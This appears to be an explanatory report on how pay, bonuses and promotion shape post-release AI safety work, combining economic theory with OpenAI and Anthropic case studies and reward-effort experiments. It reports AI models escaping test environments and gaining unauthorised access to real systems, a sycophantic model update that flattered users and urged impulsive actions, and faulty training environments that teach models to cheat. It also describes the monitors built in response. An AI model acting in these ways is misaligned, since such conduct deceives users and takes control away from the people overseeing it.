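# Pay and career incentives for AI safety work after a model's release

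## What safety staff do after a release, and how they are paid

Companies that build large AI models employ people to keep those models from causing harm. Alignment staff try to make a model behave as its developers intend, safeguards staff build the filters and usage rules around it, and a red team attacks it to find its flaws. Much of this work continues after release, when the model becomes available to customers or the public. Post-release safety work consists of watching how people use the model, repairing safeguards that stop working, testing updates, continuing to attack the live system, and dealing with incidents.

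How hard safety staff work on their tasks after a release depends partly on what their employer pays and promotes them for. Economists have studied how rewards affect effort for decades, and the software, aviation, oil drilling and banking industries have dealt with the problem in practice. AI laboratories publish very little about how they reward safety staff, so most claims about those rewards rest on theory and on comparison with these industries. Effort here means the hours, attention and care that a person gives to a task. It is separate from the result, which also depends on luck.

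### The work that remains

Some safety work can start only once a model has users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an example on its *Threat Intelligence* page. A team of investigators looks for worrying activity on Claude, then works out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were. The team then bans the accounts and uses its findings to improve safeguards.

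Monitoring is a substantial workload. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and human investigation. The total caseload was larger, because Anthropic examined only the accounts with enough detail to study.

That study also led to safeguard repairs. Anthropic updated its classifiers, programs that flag signs of misuse, to pick out the most dangerous users, and it widened a second set of detectors to cover warning signs from the banned accounts. The repairs were needed because technical skill no longer separated low-risk attackers from high-risk ones, and how they orchestrated their operations now mattered instead. A filter that looked for skilled attackers would have become worse over the year even if no one had changed it.

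Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples of incident response. In one case, investigators traced activity on Claude to an operator whose methods and targets they judged consistent with Russian state espionage, and they identified more than 20 organisations in the operator's plans and live operations. Anthropic says that in every case in the report it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and industry. The timing of this work depends on the attackers. In another case, a criminal group took only hours to get from first access at a software company to bulk theft of its data.

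Re-testing an updated model is the task with the least public detail. OpenAI, for example, first released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 and released another version under the same name that November. Safety tests on the May version don't show how the November version behaves, so someone has to run them again. Companies broadly accept this in their written policies. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine address how often to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. METR does not list the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA as addressing evaluation frequency. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code, also asks for monitoring after a model's release. A policy can promise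 a test without settling which staff will have time to run it.

### Why a release works as a milestone

A release happens on a set date. The company announces it, the team celebrates, and everyone who worked on it can cite it in a performance review. Post-release work such as monitoring has no comparable milestone, because it has no completion date and the public hears nothing when it goes well.

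The next model also comes quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of model capability. In 2026 it counted how long each top-ranked model had led the index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead through June 2026. Those 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and all of them for less than a hundred days.

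The count slightly overstates how often the lead changes, because Epoch treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Epoch says a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of the leads. A larger problem here is that the lead passes between companies, so seven weeks is not the time any one team has between launches. For a rough check, Epoch's data give these release dates for Anthropic's models: Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, Opus 4.6 on February 5, Opus 4.7 on April 16 and Opus 4.8 on May 28. The gaps are 73, 70 and 42 days, or between six and ten and a half weeks, so the pace inside one company is not very different.

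These dates don't show who worked on what, but a red-teamer who knows the last model well is an obvious person to ask for help with the next one. When releases are six to ten weeks apart, that request comes soon after the last release. Meanwhile, customers can keep using the older model, and someone has to monitor it for as long as they do.

### Salary, bonus, stock and promotion

Salary is the fixed amount an employer pays for a job. A bonus is an extra payment that the employer ties to a result, a rating or a date.

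A stock grant is a promise of shares in the company. Vesting is the schedule by which the shares become the employee's own, usually over several years of employment, and the cliff is the first stretch, during which no shares vest. Suppose an engineer is granted 48,000 shares over four years with a one-year cliff. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets no shares. At twelve months she gets 12,000, and after that 1,000 more each month. AI laboratories also pay partly in stock, and a schedule like this one rewards staying. The engineer's work changes the value of her grant only through whatever small effect it has on the share price.

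Promotion to a higher grade brings a higher salary and often larger stock grants, so one promotion can be worth more than several years of bonuses. Managers or a committee review a record of past work to decide who is promoted, which favors work that leaves a record.

Economists would call the salary flat pay, meaning pay that doesn't depend on any measure of performance. An ordinary vesting schedule is also close to flat. Bonuses and promotions, however, can reward one task more than another, whether or not the employer intends it.

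### When an employer can measure only one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the work and pay for that. For example, a factory worker might produce goods and also look after a machine. If the employer pays by the piece, the worker produces more but neglects the machine. This is the multitask problem, in which rewarding a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from one that is hard to measure. Post-release safety work is much like looking after the machine.

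In their model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task and finds that effort a burden. The employer can't see the effort, only signals of performance that are partly due to chance, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of signal. The worker adds effort to a task until the burden of one more unit equals the pay it brings. Workers also dislike pay that varies with luck, which is a drawback of any rate the employer sets.

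Suppose the employer has a signal for task 1 (launch work, say) and none at all for task 2 (post-release work). If the worker does some of both, the best rate to pay on task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome an hour on one task becomes after an hour on the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the amount of random noise in the signal.

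The most important term is B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂. If the two tasks compete for the same energy, C₁₂ is positive, and the more valuable the unmeasured task is, the lower the bonus on the measured one should be. The best bonus can be zero or negative, even if task 1 is measured perfectly. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

In an invented example, a member of safety staff chooses how many hours to spend each day on launch work (*a*) and on post-release work (*b*). Their discomfort is (*a* + *b* − 8)²/2, so it is zero at eight hours in total and rises if they work more or less than that.

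In this example, a safety employee on flat pay works 8 hours, which she does not find burdensome. She has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so she splits her time as her manager asks, with four hours on each.

Now the company adds a bonus of 2 for each launch hour. The personal cost of an extra hour is *a* + *b* − 8, so she works until that reaches 2, at a total of 10 hours. Moving an hour from post-release work to the launch earns her another 2 and is no more tiring, so she moves all of them, which gives *a* = 10 and *b* = 0. She collects 20 and bears a personal cost of 2, for a gain of 18. If she had kept her four post-release hours and worked six on the launch, she would have gained 10. A manager who looks only at total hours would think the scheme had succeeded, even though she no longer does any post-release work.

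The company notices the gap and adds a bonus of 1 for each post-release hour. Her choice doesn't change, because a launch hour still pays 2. If the bonus is exactly 2, she is indifferent again and will split her ten hours as asked. If it is higher, she drops the launch work. The right bonus is therefore hard to set. The company would also have to measure post-release work properly, and its inability to do that caused the problem in the first place.

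Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this using a building contractor, whose work includes measurable parts, such as finishing on time, and unmeasurable ones, such as attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasurable part, the best contract of this type is a fixed price with no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. That is a strong condition. An AI model still brings in revenue when nobody maintains its safeguards, and a company that cares mostly about launches might knowingly accept fewer hours of post-release work.

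### What the example leaves out

The all-or-nothing outcome comes from assuming that an hour of one task is exactly as tiring, or as pleasant, as an hour of the other, so that only the total, *a* + *b*, matters to the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this assumption for most of their paper and list it among their caveats. But people prefer some tasks to others, and those who choose safety jobs probably have stronger preferences than most.

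The example can also include professional pride and concern about harm. Suppose the first post-release hour of the day is worth nearly 4 to her personally, and each further hour is worth less, until additional hours are worth nothing after four (her gain from *b* hours is 4*b* − *b*²/2). On flat pay she now chooses four hours of each kind of work without being asked. With the launch bonus of 2 she still works ten hours, but she does post-release work only until another hour of it is worth 2 to her, which happens at two hours. The extra bonus of 1, which had no effect before, now raises this to three hours.

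| Pay | Tasks are perfect substitutes | She cares about post-release work |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 hours, split as asked | 4 launch, 4 post-release |
| Bonus of 2 per launch hour | 10 launch, 0 post-release | 8 launch, 2 post-release |
| The same, plus 1 per post-release hour | 10 launch, 0 post-release | 7 launch, 3 post-release |
| The same, plus 2 per post-release hour | 10 hours, split as asked | 6 launch, 4 post-release |

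Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same algebra for a worker who enjoys doing personal business on company time. In both cases, the bonus competes with what the worker values for its own sake. Caring about harm halves the damage in this numerical example. How much it helps at a real laboratory depends on how strongly people care, which nobody has measured.

In the formula, monitoring supports launch work only if an hour of monitoring makes launch work easier for the same person. Post-release work can also feed into the next model, and Anthropic's investigators do pass on what they find to the people who improve the safeguards. But if the benefit goes to a colleague or to the company as a whole, the bonus draws staff away from monitoring just as strongly.

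Reputation is a further motive. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled a worker who has no bonus contract and whose ability employers don't know. Employers judge ability from results and set future wages accordingly, so the worker puts in extra effort now to look able later. Economists call this incentive career concerns. It is strongest early on, when employers know little about the worker, and weakens as they see more results, unless the worker's ability keeps changing. Holmstrom concluded that career concerns can help or harm the firm, depending on how closely the worker's interest in reputation aligns with the firm's interest in returns. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in the mathematics and found the results qualitatively the same.

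Concern for their reputation could draw safety staff either to launch work or to work after a release. Future employers can see a launch, but they can't easily tell whether a quarter without incidents reflects good monitoring or a lack of attacks. That would push people towards launch work even where no bonus exists. But a public failure of a safeguard can hurt the people responsible for it, and investigators can point to published misuse reports as evidence of their work. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the team's work, though, so a future employer can't easily judge one person's ability from it.

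Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by removing the competition for the worker's time, rather than relying on motives. A rule that whoever is on incident duty does no launch work that week would do this without requiring any subtle measurement. They also show that an employer can benefit from sorting tasks into separate jobs, giving the hard-to-measure work to one person on weaker bonuses and the easy-to-measure work to another on stronger ones. This is an argument for a dedicated post-release team. They acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated and that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide them. The model also assumes that people keep the same tasks permanently, which doesn't fit a company that launches a new model every couple of months.

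### Effort, staffing and authority

The discussion so far concerns one person's effort. After a release, the number of people assigned to the model can also fall, and so can their authority to hold back an update, have a model withdrawn or get engineers to fix what they found.

Slackening by safety staff and transfers to other work are easy to confuse from outside. If ten people each spend four hours a day on a released model, they work 40 hours in total. That total falls to 20 if everyone slackens to two hours, or if a manager moves five of them to the next model and the other five carry on as before. Customers would see the same slow repairs in both cases. A better bonus might help with the slackening but not with the transfer, since the five who stayed were never slacking.

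A safety team can lose authority without working fewer hours. All ten people can work as hard as ever while the list of flaws they have reported grows, because no one is obliged to act on it. Over time they will probably put in less effort too, since it is hard to stay careful about reports that nobody reads.

The distinction matters for judging evidence from AI companies. Departures and reorganisations become public fairly often, and they bear on staffing and authority, but they are weak evidence of how hard the remaining people work. Pay can still contribute to a fall in staffing through the incentives of managers. A manager whose own bonus or promotion depends on the next launch faces the same choice as the woman in the example, except that she is deciding how other people spend their hours.

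## What is known about safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic after releases

OpenAI and Anthropic have described their safety work in some detail, usually after something went wrong. Together with press reports, their accounts often show whether a company moved people to or from safety work, or changed who could stop a launch. They contain very little about how hard anyone worked in the weeks after a release.

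### GPT-4o and the Superalignment team, 2024

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun, and the testers completed the evaluations in a single week. A representative of the testing team agreed that the schedule had been compressed but said a week was enough. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

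The representative had also agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model, which the team had already tested. The team did practice runs for a few weeks and booked evaluators in several cities, so effort probably rose as the launch approached. The team's authority was limited, though, because bad results could change which version OpenAI launched but presumably not the launch date.

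All of that happened before the release, but it affects later work because the people who monitor the live model have to find whatever a rushed test missed.

Some testing continued after May. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published on August 8, 2024, reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. Their testing of the API, which developers use to access the model, was still under way when OpenAI wrote the card. Part of this work may have been preparation for another launch, since OpenAI had held back some multimedia features in May to continue its safety work. Because the red-teamers were outsiders, their activity is also a poor guide to how OpenAI's own staff spent their time.

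The Superalignment team broke up in the same weeks. OpenAI had set it up in July 2023 to prevent existential risks from far more advanced systems, and had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, reports that OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources and disbanded it in less than a year. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May. OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation the day after the GPT-4o launch, and Leike left within days, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

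Both staffing and authority changed here, because OpenAI broke up a team that had two senior leaders and a claim on computing power, and spread its remaining members across other departments. But the team worked on future systems, so its closure is weak evidence about the upkeep of GPT-4o. Some of its members may have done more work on released models in their new jobs. The launch is also unlikely to have caused both departures, because Sutskever had been absent from the company since the previous November, when he voted to remove its chief executive and then changed his mind.

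### The over-flattering update, April 2025

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI made five major updates to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in its first year, and each needed new safety tests.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it acknowledges possible harm to users' mental health. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

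The problem came partly from training. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' feedback, which together weakened the main reward that had kept the model's behaviour in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI's evaluations before release didn't catch the problem. Testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but not explicitly at sycophancy, and a small trial with users gave good results.

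Some expert testers said the GPT-4o update "felt slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its internal experts spend significant time with each new model before launch. These sessions are meant to catch what other tests miss.

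The testers spent the time and had the right suspicion, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. Lack of effort was therefore probably not the main problem, and paying testers for longer hours would have done little good. OpenAI's remedies dealt mostly with authority. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, and it added an "alpha" test phase before release. Outsiders can't easily check whether testers use the new power, because an update that they block never reaches the public.

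The withdrawal was quick, but users were complaining loudly, so staff didn't need especially close monitoring to notice the fault. A subtler fault would be a better test of monitoring.

### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers, spring 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic made the largest documented move of staff towards safety and security. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic posted on August 31, describes a company-wide effort to harden its defences that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

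Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned this move alongside Anthropic's response to incidents it discovered in July. The move came more than three months earlier. Anthropic said in April that it was acting because its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, its own use of AI agents had outgrown the existing controls, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

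The reassignment was always meant to be temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 during those weeks, though product development slowed. Much of the work protected the company's own systems, for example by cutting the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It is unclear how many of the 150 worked on safeguards for customers' use.

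In the same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about four weeks. Training environments are the tasks on which a model earns rewards during reinforcement learning (RL), and a faulty one can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and by spring faults were accumulating faster than staff could deal with them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them.

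Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Few other details in either company's accounts bear so directly on how careful people were, but the reviewers might have been careless, overloaded, or used to a detector that was often wrong. Anthropic doesn't seem to blame carelessness alone, since it is trying to make the detectors more precise as well as making flags harder to dismiss. The reviewers were checking material for future models, so the example applies to post-release work only because monitoring a live model involves similar judgments about automated flags.

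### The response to the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched its own records and on July 30 reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests, but an outside company's test environment had been left open to the internet by mistake.

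A September letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office cites the company's account that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Most of those three months fell during or just after the security drive, when far more people than usual were working on the company's defences. Anthropic says the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, so extra staff couldn't help much with the records it wasn't checking.

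Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it announced a further pause in training its most capable models. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios reports that the aim was to gain time to install real-time monitoring and harden the test environments. By August 31 most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

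The new monitoring can stop a model's activity without anyone acting. Fortune describes tools at OpenAI that alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the activity if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's version blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic stops give safety staff more authority because they don't have to persuade anyone to halt a run. The system also depends less on reviewers' effort, since a distracted reviewer causes a delay instead of missing the incident. But colleagues are waiting for the run to restart, and reviewers under that pressure could dismiss alerts too readily, as some did with the training environments.

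More monitoring doesn't improve a weak test. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Staff at both companies very likely worked harder in August, though neither company has said how much harder. The incidents also happened during testing, so the response is better evidence of how the companies react to a scare than of how they look after models that customers are using.

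### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

A surge needs a trigger, but Anthropic also has a standing scheme, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its safety policy. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic reports whether it has met each goal and sets new ones when it has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the goals are not hard commitments, but that the company will openly grade its progress on them.

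For post-release work, the most useful feature is that the deadlines don't depend on launches. A goal due on January 1 is still due then even if the company releases three models in the autumn. The policy also calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models, including older ones. In each report, Anthropic has to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed.

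Anthropic (2026) calls the roadmap a "forcing function". Many of the goals need people from several departments, and the company hopes that a public deadline will help them coordinate and prioritize the work. It acknowledges in the policy that such work can conflict with immediate competitive and commercial priorities. This conflict resembles the multitask problem, and the roadmap is an attempt to give hard-to-see work a visible result.

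The first results came on April 2, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had achieved two goals. One was to start two ambitious security projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. The other was to finish an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, which matters for monitoring because investigators can't study deleted records. Anthropic had promised to follow the report with a new goal or to announce that there would be none. On May 5 it chose to set none, saying that a major project on the subject was under way and that other internal processes would keep it moving.

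The table follows Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals that the company has completed or changed.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1 | Done by April 2; replaced with goals for two projects |
| Report on data retention | April 1 | Done March 29; no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a highly secure research setup | May 15 | Moved to September 30; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
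| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30 | Done |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1 | Declared complete on July 8; replaced with two goals due December 15 and January 15, 2027 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | October 1 | Retired on October 19 |
| Internal red-teaming that matches outside bug hunters | January 1, 2027 | Done October 6 |

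The secure research setup fell behind schedule because Anthropic put the resources into a broader security goal during the spring. Outsiders can see this trade-off only because Anthropic had published the original date.

Some of the goals also reduce the need for sustained human effort. For the red-teaming goal, Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with outsiders who were paid to find ways past the company's biological weapons safeguards. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Staff can rerun a system like this after every update without depending on anyone's continued interest, but they still have to repair the flaws it finds.

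The retired goal is a harder case. As part of it, Anthropic staff checked a sample of training data against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It ran the check again on another sample and again found nothing. Dropping a redundant check is sensible, but a company could give the same reason for dropping a check for a problem that hasn't occurred yet. Staff also don't earn much credit for running a check that finds nothing.

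The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic introduced the non-binding roadmap as it dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions, but lowered none of its existing protections. The blogger Zvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and sees almost no meaningful commitments left about decisions to release models. Anthropic chooses the roadmap's goals, grades them and can retire them, so the deadlines put less pressure on management than ones it could not change.

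The company's record over eight months is still fairly good, and it published the delay and the retirement along with the successes. Neither the roadmap nor the policy's section on it mentions staff pay or promotion, so any effect on individuals has to come from public embarrassment, pride or their managers. The goals also favour work that can be finished, such as a prototype or a report, so someone who spends the quarter reviewing alerts may contribute to none of them.

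### Whether attention lasts after a serious error

The response to the July incidents would be less reassuring if it wore off by the next launch. The most relevant evidence on whether such responses last comes from drug companies. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed a theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, 17 years apart, and tested it on every pharmaceutical firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

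Of the 146 firms, 48 (33%) had a serious error during the period. A serious error could be the withdrawal of a drug on safety grounds, a regulator's refusal to approve one, or a new boxed warning on a label. The researchers measured a firm's attention to innovation by its patent applications, and its attention to safety by its drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that after a serious error, patent applications fell significantly and the measures of attention to safety rose, but the extra caution declined over time.

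In *Never Again… Until Next Time* (Polidoro), one of the researchers names complacency as the most common reason for the decline. After a long stretch without errors, people come to see old warning signs as normal and turn their attention to launching products. Staff turnover, reorganisations and new leaders, all common at AI laboratories, also contribute.

A firm whose drug runs into safety trouble may have to do more trials, whatever its managers are paying attention to. The measures will fall when those trials end, which could explain part of the apparent forgetting. The data also describe whole firms, so they can't separate people trying less hard from managers moving people elsewhere.

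Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned the theory into a simulation. It uses no new data, and attention fades in it by assumption, so it can't confirm that attention fades in reality. It does make clear which number is missing. If no further error occurs, their equation for attention reduces to

A(t) = A₀ · e^(−t/T)

where A₀ is attention just after the error, t is the time since then, and T is how slowly attention wears off. Half of it has gone after about 0.69 · T. If T were six months, which is an invented figure, half the extra attention would be gone in about four months, or roughly two Anthropic releases. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what T is for them. Liu and Triantis also cite research in which organisations lost knowledge gained from failures more slowly than knowledge gained from successes, which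 is mildly encouraging.

The laboratories fit the first half of the drug-company pattern: after July they slowed some development and increased monitoring, much as the drug firms filed fewer patents and ran more tests. It is too early to judge whether they will also fit the second half, forgetting, because Anthropic's October 19 update came less than three months after it reported the incidents. Anthropic's April reassignment ended by early summer, but this was not forgetting, because it ended when teams met criteria that Anthropic had set in advance.

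Some results of a surge can also outlast it. For example, a computing cluster set to block outgoing traffic by default keeps blocking it after the engineers return to product work, unless someone changes the setting. Fading attention would do the most harm in reviewing alerts and investigating accounts, because those tasks need people every week.

### The missing measurements

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic documents discussed here reports how safety staff's hours or output change over time after a release. Useful data would show, for each model and week, how many people worked on its safety, how many hours they spent, how many reported flaws were still open and how long repairs took. The data would also need to include how much the model was used and how often it was attacked. An old model may need less attention as customers move to a newer one, so a fall in hours could be reasonable.

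Without such a series, people tend to judge effort by resignations and team closures, which are weak evidence of it. Unhappy staff don't always leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and criticised its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. A count of departures would leave out these colleagues, as well as the 150 Anthropic engineers who changed their work without leaving the company.

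Team closures are ambiguous for a similar reason. If a company disbands a safety team of 20, post-release work gains 20 people if they all move to monitoring released models and none if they all move to the next launch. The headline is the same in both cases. Response times are somewhat better evidence because they concern the work itself. But OpenAI's three days to withdraw its update and Anthropic's three months to find its first incident involved such different problems that comparing them provides almost no evidence about effort.

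## Experiments on effort after a bonus is paid or withdrawn

Researchers studying other jobs and settings often look for a post-reward dip, a fall in effort after someone has earned a reward or an employer has stopped offering one. To detect a dip, they need to know how hard the person would have worked with no reward. Someone who works harder to earn a bonus and then returns to their usual pace has slowed down, but is working no less than they would have without the bonus.

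### Coffee cards and frequent-flyer status

In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) studied a café that gave customers a free coffee after ten purchases. Customers bought coffee more often the closer they came to the free one. Internet users who rated songs for reward certificates also visited the rating site more often, and rated more songs per visit, as they approached the reward.

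In the researchers' model, effort depends on how much of the original distance to the reward remains, as a share of the total. A customer with an empty 10-stamp coffee card has 100% left. The researchers gave some customers a 12-stamp card with two stamps already on it, so they still needed ten coffees but had only 10/12 (83%) of the distance left. Columbia Business School reports that these customers finished the card in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 days for customers with the regular card.

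The model also predicts a slowdown after the reward, because the remaining distance goes from 10% just before the tenth coffee back to 100% on a new card. Customers did slow down when they started their second card, then sped up again towards the end of it. Kivetz and colleagues call this post-reward resetting. The customers may have just returned to the pace at which they started the first card, rather than dropping below it.

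Nunes and Drèze (2010), in *Recurring Goals and Learning*, found that people slow down after a reward but stay faster than they were at the start of their first attempt. Their explanation is that success teaches people they can reach the goal, so they try harder the next time. In airline data, travellers who had earned frequent-flyer status began the following year by flying more often than before.

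That result has an obvious weakness, since people who earn status often have jobs that require travel, and the perks give them a reason to stay with the airline. Nunes and Drèze therefore added two more controlled studies. In one, based on imagined scenarios, people felt more capable when a programme paid out at every $500 instead of every $1,000, but rewards at every $100 were so easy to earn that they put people off. In the other, participants judged from an experimenter's face whether he or she was lying, in either three sets of ten trials or a single set of thirty. Completing a set raised their confidence in their ability, even after allowing for how well they had done. These two studies support the explanation, but they concern confidence and forecasts of effort more than effort itself.

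### A dip that lasted about 90 seconds

Coffee purchases are weaker evidence about work than an experiment that offers people a bonus for a task, withdraws it and keeps observing them. Goswami (2016) took this approach in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* because he thought earlier laboratory experiments had stopped too soon. Those experiments found that adults did less of a task immediately after a reward ended. Many psychologists concluded that rewards do lasting damage to intrinsic motivation, a person's interest in doing a task for its own sake.

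Goswami recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Each participant made 30 choices between a maths problem and an entertaining television advert, both lasting 30 seconds. The problem was to find two numbers in a grid of twelve that added up to 10. The first round of eight choices carried no bonus. In the second round of ten, half the participants could earn 5 cents for each correct answer, while the control group earned no bonus. The last round of twelve carried no bonus for anyone. Participants knew that the bonus covered only one round, but they didn't know how long each round would last, so they couldn't easily save their effort for the paid one.

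In the first experiment, with 77 people, the rewarded group chose maths 88% of the time during the bonus round, against 61% for the control group. This was about 2.7 extra attempts per person over ten choices. On the first choice after the bonus ended, the rewarded group dropped to 53%, against 72% for the control group. But Goswami found no overall loss across the twelve choices in the last round, where the two groups were almost level at 66% and 65%.

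With so few people, the difference on that first choice was only just statistically significant. Goswami then pooled data from ten of his experiments, with 1,098 participants, and found the same pattern much more clearly. The dip lasted roughly three choices, or 90 seconds. After that the rewarded group recovered, and over the whole last round it did slightly more maths than would be expected from its starting level and the control group's behaviour. Even on the first choice, fewer than half of the rewarded group (41%) fell below their own starting level, compared with 26% of the control group.

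Goswami later published this work with Oleg Urminsky, one of the researchers on the café study, as *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017). They think people want a rest after working hard for a modest reward. The dissertation tests this by changing what happens during or after the bonus round. Each row of the table shows how often people chose the effortful task at the first opportunity after the bonus ended, and how often the control group in the same experiment chose it.

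| Bonus and what followed it | Rewarded group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per answer, no break | 58% | 63% |
| 5 cents, then an easy 90-second activity | 66% | 63% |
| 5 cents, then a 90-second activity with choices to make | 48% | 63% |
| 5 cents, in another experiment | 45% | 56% |
| 50 cents, in that same experiment | 63% | 56% |
| 5 cents, then spelling problems in place of maths | 63% | 65% |

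The break experiment tested whether the dip after a bonus came from a need for rest or from rewards making people feel controlled. If people felt controlled, letting them choose their own activity after the bonus should have restored some of their sense of freedom and reduced the dip. The dip remained, which fits the rest explanation because choosing takes effort. It disappeared when Goswami assigned people an easy activity, such as matching logos to brand names.

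The results for the larger bonus are also hard to reconcile with damaged motivation, because most versions of that theory predict more damage from more money. People offered 50 cents attempted as many problems during the bonus round as people offered 5 cents (89% in both groups), but showed no dip afterwards. In the last round, they chose maths 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the control group. They could also earn up to $5 on top of a $1.75 fee, which is unusually high pay for an online study.

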